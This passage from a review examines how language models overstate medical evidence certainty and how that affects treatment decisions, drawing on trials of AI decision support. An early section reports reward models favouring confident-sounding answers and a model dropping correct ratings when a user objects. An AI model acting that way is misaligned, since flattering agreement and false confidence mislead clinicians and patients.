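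Developers can make a model less dependent on old ratings by training it to grade the evidence in the prompt, so that adding a new trial can change the grade. A rule-based tool can recalculate a rating in the same way. Software that looks up ratings instead should show the date of the reviewers' last search and look for later trials. It could also compare the size of those trials with that of the original evidence. The 2016 estimate for severe asthma attacks came from 680 participants, so one new trial of that size would have doubled the evidence and justified a warning that the rating might be out of date. Deka and Singh's retrieval results suggest that an automatic search would miss many new trials, so some old ratings would still look current.

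The last problem comes from preference training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people like. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Leng's team found in 2024 that the programs that predict these preferences gave higher scores to confident-sounding answers. Leng's team proposed two corrections that reward confidence only when it matches correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both on trivia questions and measured calibration errors of 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the untrained model's 0.346. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' own reward reduced the error to 0.023. A team may not get the best possible results from rival methods, but this difference is large.

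People also tend to like agreement, and a model that agrees too readily may abandon a rating when a user objects. Koneru and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in which the user cited leading climate scientists who disagreed with the correct label. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9 to 4.3 percent. It recovered to 38.1 percent when the prompt included a summary of the evidence, and to 58.6 percent when the prompt also included the experts' account of their confidence. That account describes their confidence in standard terms, so a model that followed it should have been right nearly every time.

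That experiment used small models and concerned climate, so medical software built on a stronger model may be steadier. As a simple precaution, developers can still have ordinary software display a panel's rating in a fixed box beside the answer, where nothing the user types can change it.

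## Effects on treatment decisions

An overstated claim harms a patient only if it changes what the patient or the clinician does. Whether it changes their decision depends on the treatment's harms and the alternatives as well as on the evidence.

### When overstated evidence changes a prescription

Suppose that, according to a summary, a drug prevents 3 heart attacks per 100 patients and has side effects as bad as 2 heart attacks per 100. A doctor who accepts these figures as certain expects a net benefit equal to preventing 1 heart attack per 100 patients, and prescribes the drug. A second doctor knows that the evidence for the benefit is weak and gives it a 50 percent chance of being real. That doctor expects the drug to prevent 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 heart attacks per 100, which is less than the harm, and doesn't prescribe it.

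The drug is worth taking only if 3p is greater than 2, where p is the chance that the effect is real, so p must be above 67 percent. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, use a general form of this rule:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Here pₜ is the threshold probability, B is the net benefit of treating if the effect is real, and H is the net harm if it is not. In the example, B is 3 − 2 = 1 and H is 2, so the threshold is again 67 percent.

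Overstated evidence changes the decision only if it moves the doctor's estimate across the threshold. If the side effects were half as bad, the threshold would be 33 percent and both doctors would prescribe the drug. If they were twice as bad, the drug would do more harm than good even if it worked, and neither doctor would prescribe it after doing the calculation.

When the decision does change, the average loss can be small. If 50 percent is the right estimate, the loss from the first doctor's prescriptions is equivalent to half a heart attack per 100 patients, which no single doctor would notice. But if a widely used chatbot led to the same prescription for 100,000 people, the loss would be equivalent to 500 heart attacks.

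The 50 percent is the second doctor's own estimate, since GRADE does not convert its four levels into probabilities. The drug may also work, but less well than reported. If it is equally likely to prevent 3 heart attacks per 100 or 1, the expected benefit is 2, and the decision is evenly balanced. The doctor therefore needs a rating of the certainty that the drug prevents at least 2 heart attacks per 100, rather than the certainty that it has any benefit.

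Djulbegovic and Hozo apply their rule to a trial of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus. The investigators stopped the trial after 121 of a planned 150 patients because 88 percent of those on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59 percent of those on both treatments. The combined treatment killed 2 percent. This gave a benefit-to-harm ratio (B/H) of 13.5 and a treatment threshold of only 7 percent, far below the estimated 95 percent chance that the combination was better. In a worse scenario, in which the treatment killed 12 percent, the threshold rose to 41 percent and the chance of a real advantage fell to 80 percent. The rule still favoured the combination, but the confidence intervals for the threshold (11 to 72 percent) and the chance of an advantage (61 to 99 percent) overlapped.

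### The value of waiting

A doctor who is unsure can sometimes wait for better evidence. Suppose a large trial will settle next year whether the heart drug works. Doctors who wait will prescribe it only if it works. The table shows the net number of heart attacks prevented per 100 patients. The last column compares waiting with the better of the two ways of deciding now, prescribing or not prescribing.

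| Chance that the effect is real | Prescribe now | Prescribe only if the trial confirms the effect | Value of the trial's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

At 80 percent, doctors who wait can also expect to prevent 0.4 fewer heart attacks for every 100 patients they leave untreated during the trial, and 0.4 more for every 100 they see afterwards. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if more patients come after the trial than go untreated during it. If the treatment is a tablet that patients can stop taking, doctors may not have to choose between treating and waiting, because they can prescribe it while the trial continues. The case for waiting is stronger with surgery because it can't be undone.

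Overstated evidence makes waiting for a trial seem less valuable than it is. A doctor who believes that the chance is 95 percent, when it should be 50, will think the trial's answer is worth 0.1 instead of 0.5. Patients who believe the same may refuse to join a trial in which they might not get the drug. Djulbegovic and Hozo give the example of stem cell transplants for breast cancer. Tens of thousands of women had this toxic and expensive treatment based on early trials, until randomised trials found that it worked no better than ordinary chemotherapy and did more harm.

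### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Guideline panels weigh benefits and harms in a similar way, though usually without a formula. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a strong recommendation means that all or almost all well-informed patients would choose the treatment, while a weak or conditional one means that most would but a minority would not. *Core GRADE 7* therefore reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

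GRADE's developers have described five such circumstances. The examples come from Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in a deadly illness | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, based on evidence from seasonal influenza |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs |
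| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Clearing *H. pylori* bacteria before trying radiotherapy for an early lymphoma |
| Two options certainly work equally well, and one may be riskier | Against the riskier option | Some newer blood thinners for women planning a pregnancy |
| The benefit is modest and the harm may be catastrophic | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

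The threshold rule explains the first case. If a drug might prevent 30 deaths per 100 patients and its side effects are as bad as 2 deaths, it is worth giving when its chance of working is above 2/30, or about 7 percent. Even very weak evidence may be enough. The other four recommendations favour avoiding a harm or a cost, so a panel can make them without being sure of the benefit.

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes these as situations in which a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Djulbegovic and Hozo put numbers on regret. If people will accept an expected loss of no more than a share r of the net benefit, p must be at least

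pᵣ = 1 − r × B/H

In the worse scenario for oesophageal cancer, B/H was 1.4. People willing to lose 30 percent of the benefit would need a 58 percent chance that the combination was better, and people willing to lose only 10 percent would need an 86 percent chance. The estimated chance of 80 percent was enough for the first group but not for the second group, although both had the same evidence.

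Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence more often than the word "special" implies. Chong and colleagues found 151 strong recommendations made under GRADE in eight Irish national guidelines. Of these, 96 (64 percent) rested on weak evidence or none: 60 on very low certainty evidence, 18 on low certainty evidence and 18 on no studies at all. The researchers could match 55 of the 78 based on low or very low certainty evidence to one of the five situations, most often a deadly illness, but no guideline had given such a situation as its reason. Many of the others concerned local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task, and a trial would hardly help with those. Half the guidelines dealt with emergencies, so the 64 percent is probably higher than usual. In UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, the share was 12 percent.

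Software therefore can't treat a strong recommendation as a sign of strong evidence. In the Irish guidelines, a model that did so would be wrong nearly two times in three. Conversely, a doctor who sees only "low certainty" beside oseltamivir might withhold it from a patient with avian influenza, so a display needs to show both the certainty rating and the recommendation.

### Trials of decision support

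Decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient or question. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomised trials of a language model used this way. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. Median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8).

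GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians did not benefit from much of what it could do. Goh's team suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody tested these explanations.

Goh's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), is more relevant here because its five cases required decisions about treatment, as well as tests and follow-up. Among the 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent and those without it scored 35.7 percent, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

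The scoring limits what this result can show about overstated evidence. Raters did not deduct points for bad answers, so a physician could list a poorly supported treatment beside a good one without losing points. Longer answers also scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Raters separately judged 7.7 percent of answers in the GPT-4 group and 7.5 percent in the other group capable of causing severe harm, which gives no sign that the advice made decisions more dangerous.

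*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, notes that the two trials also differed in their tasks and scoring. Their results therefore do not show that language models help with treatment but not with diagnosis, and a more recent trial did find a benefit for diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett's team found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Again, the physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

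The largest trial with real patients took place at Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which at first gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda then redesigned it to give feedback automatically at important points in a visit, without overwhelming clinicians with alerts. In a quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

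*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis.

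Among 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed in 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which pointed towards fewer failures with the tool. This reversal may be due to the uneven spread of the groups across clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients (interval 13 fewer to 1 more). A GRADE reviewer assessing whether the tool reduces failures at all would rate this evidence down for imprecision.

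A panel of family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (interval 1.25 to 2.34). But correct antibiotic use did not clearly differ (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55), nor did how often clinicians started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Clinicians could copy the model's text into the record, so the written plans may have improved more than the care. The antibiotic and blood pressure groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

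AI Consult marked its feedback green, yellow or red to show how serious a problem the model had found. The colours did not show how certain the evidence was, so a red alert could be based on several large trials or on custom. The panel judged 92 percent of 1,000 outputs with red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. Clinicians in these clinics seem to have ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

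Feedback from a language model can change prescribing for a large share of patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a plan for each patient, read a model's feedback and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. If the feedback had overstated the evidence for particular drugs, it could have affected many patients' treatment.

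### What happens when the advice is wrong

In a trial by Qazi's team, summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians assessed six fictional cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions. These physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, even though they had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. About 70 percent of participants consulted the suggestions, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger than the average effect.

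Earlier experiments with other kinds of AI had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour's team in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which incorrect advice misled physicians whether or not the researchers attributed it to AI. Physicians with less experience of the task were more susceptible.

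*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports how often this happens among specialists. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 percent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the 25 percent line 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers put the rate of harmful switches at 7 percent (38/560). This understates how often wrong advice swayed experts who were initially right, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

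Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the effect of overstated evidence in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis or treatment. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, generated with Llama 4 Scout. They then judged whether each citation supported that answer and could change their own.

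The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA had the right answer.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
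| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues warn that citations can lead physicians to accept wrong answers, and the drop from 92 to 35 percent is striking even with such small numbers. But it was sensible to give weight to the citations, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive (84 percent), compared with 50 of the 75 where none did (67 percent). Physicians who always deferred to CORA would have been right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, while the actual physicians were right in 141. On average, they relied on CORA too little, but they relied on it too much when a citation made a wrong answer look sound.

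The comparison also wasn't randomised. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely both to see support for it in the citation and to switch to it. To isolate the citation's effect, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer to some physicians with a citation and to others without one. CORA also didn't rate the evidence it cited, so a case report on one patient could appear beside a national guideline as if they were equally reliable.

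*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) suggests that clinicians have difficulty correcting such mistakes even after seeing how their patients do. In its experiments, physicians decided whether to treat each patient in a series, guided by an AI's classification, and then saw the outcomes. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, and the physicians may have assumed that it was reliable. Users of commercial medical software could easily make the same assumption.

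### Trials of confidence displays

Clinicians might rely on an AI system more selectively if they could see its level of certainty. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two studies of the effect of showing clinicians this information. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty, perhaps because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain.

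In a melanoma experiment, showing clinicians an AI system's confidence hardly affected their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that clinicians who could see the system's confidence rated their own at 7.82 on average when the system was confident and 7.69 when it was not, a gap of 0.13 points. When they could not see it, the gap was already 0.07, presumably because the same images were hard for people and machines, so the display added only about 0.06 points.

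In a randomised trial, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

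| Display | Correct answers | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, though a warning should make them agree less. People who saw a score for each step searched the web less often (on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in the group without a display), perhaps because the detailed layout made the answer seem already checked.

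Each group gave only 384 answers, so the trial could have missed an improvement of about five points. It is also a poor test of what a good display could do, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary, often overconfident estimates of uncertainty. A display can't help people spot wrong answers if the model is as confident in them as in correct ones. The scores also described the model's confidence, not the certainty of the medical evidence.

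General warnings seem to make people more suspicious without making them feel better able to judge. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by about half a standard deviation, and health-specific cards lowered it more. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on a model. The researchers measured attitudes, not decisions, so participants may have made better decisions without feeling more confident, or may have become warier of good and bad answers alike.

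### What this implies for overstated evidence

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians or patients to see a certainty rating beside a model's advice and then measured which treatment they chose. The table shows what the main trials tested instead.

| Trial | Certainty of evidence shown | Treatment choice measured | Errors in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | No | No | None added |
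| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | No | Yes, in written cases | None added |
| Agweyu and colleagues | No, colours showed severity | Yes, with real patients | None added |
| Qazi's team, in NEJM Clinician | No | No, diagnostic reasoning | Deliberate errors |
| Chanda and colleagues | No, only citations | Partly, in multiple-choice questions | CORA's own wrong answers |
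| Villavicencio and colleagues | No, model confidence | No, factual questions | Half the answers wrong |
| Zhou and colleagues | No, warnings about AI | No, attitudes | Not tested |

Everett's trial and the Nigerian study compared work done with and without AI, so they did not isolate the effect of overstated evidence either. SPIIN varied how favourably abstracts presented the evidence, but it measured perceived benefit rather than prescribing.

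The figures from the wrong-advice trials, 7 percent for the tissue samples and 65 percent for CORA's cited errors, can't be used to estimate the effects of overstated evidence. A wrong diagnosis often conflicts with something in the patient's record, which gives the doctor a chance to notice it. If a model writes "moderate certainty" when reviewers rated the evidence low, nothing about the patient contradicts it, and the doctor would have to look up the review to catch the error. Doctors may therefore accept overstated evidence even more often than wrong answers. But a wrong diagnosis usually leads to the wrong treatment, while overstated evidence changes a treatment only when the decision was close enough for the difference in certainty to matter.

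The trials without added errors provide a weak upper limit on harm. The advice that clinicians received in Kenya included anything GPT-4o overstated, and the interval allows for at most about 1 extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients. That is reassuring for the short-term care these clinics provide, where 60 percent of patients had a fever or an infection. It is little help in judging the effect on decisions about drugs that people take for years to prevent a heart attack or a fracture, because the drugs' benefits and harms would not show up within 14 days. A small change in certainty can matter in those decisions.

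A direct test of whether certainty ratings affect treatment decisions would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write cases in which the decision is close and give every clinician the same patient details, estimated effect and model advice. They would randomly assign clinicians to see the reviewers' real certainty rating, a rating one or two levels too high, or no rating, and record whether each clinician prescribed the treatment. They would tell participants about the false ratings afterwards.

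Suppose that 50 percent would prescribe with the real rating and 60 percent with the inflated one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 384

decisions in each group, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that chance and a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If each clinician judged eight cases, the decisions of one clinician would resemble each other. With the correlation of 0.2 that Villavicencio and colleagues assumed in planning their trial, the number would rise by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, to about 920 decisions, or 115 clinicians per group. That is more than in Goh's trials but well within reach of an online study. The cases should include some treatments with strong evidence, because a rating that made clinicians prescribe less of everything would not have helped them tell good evidence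 from bad.
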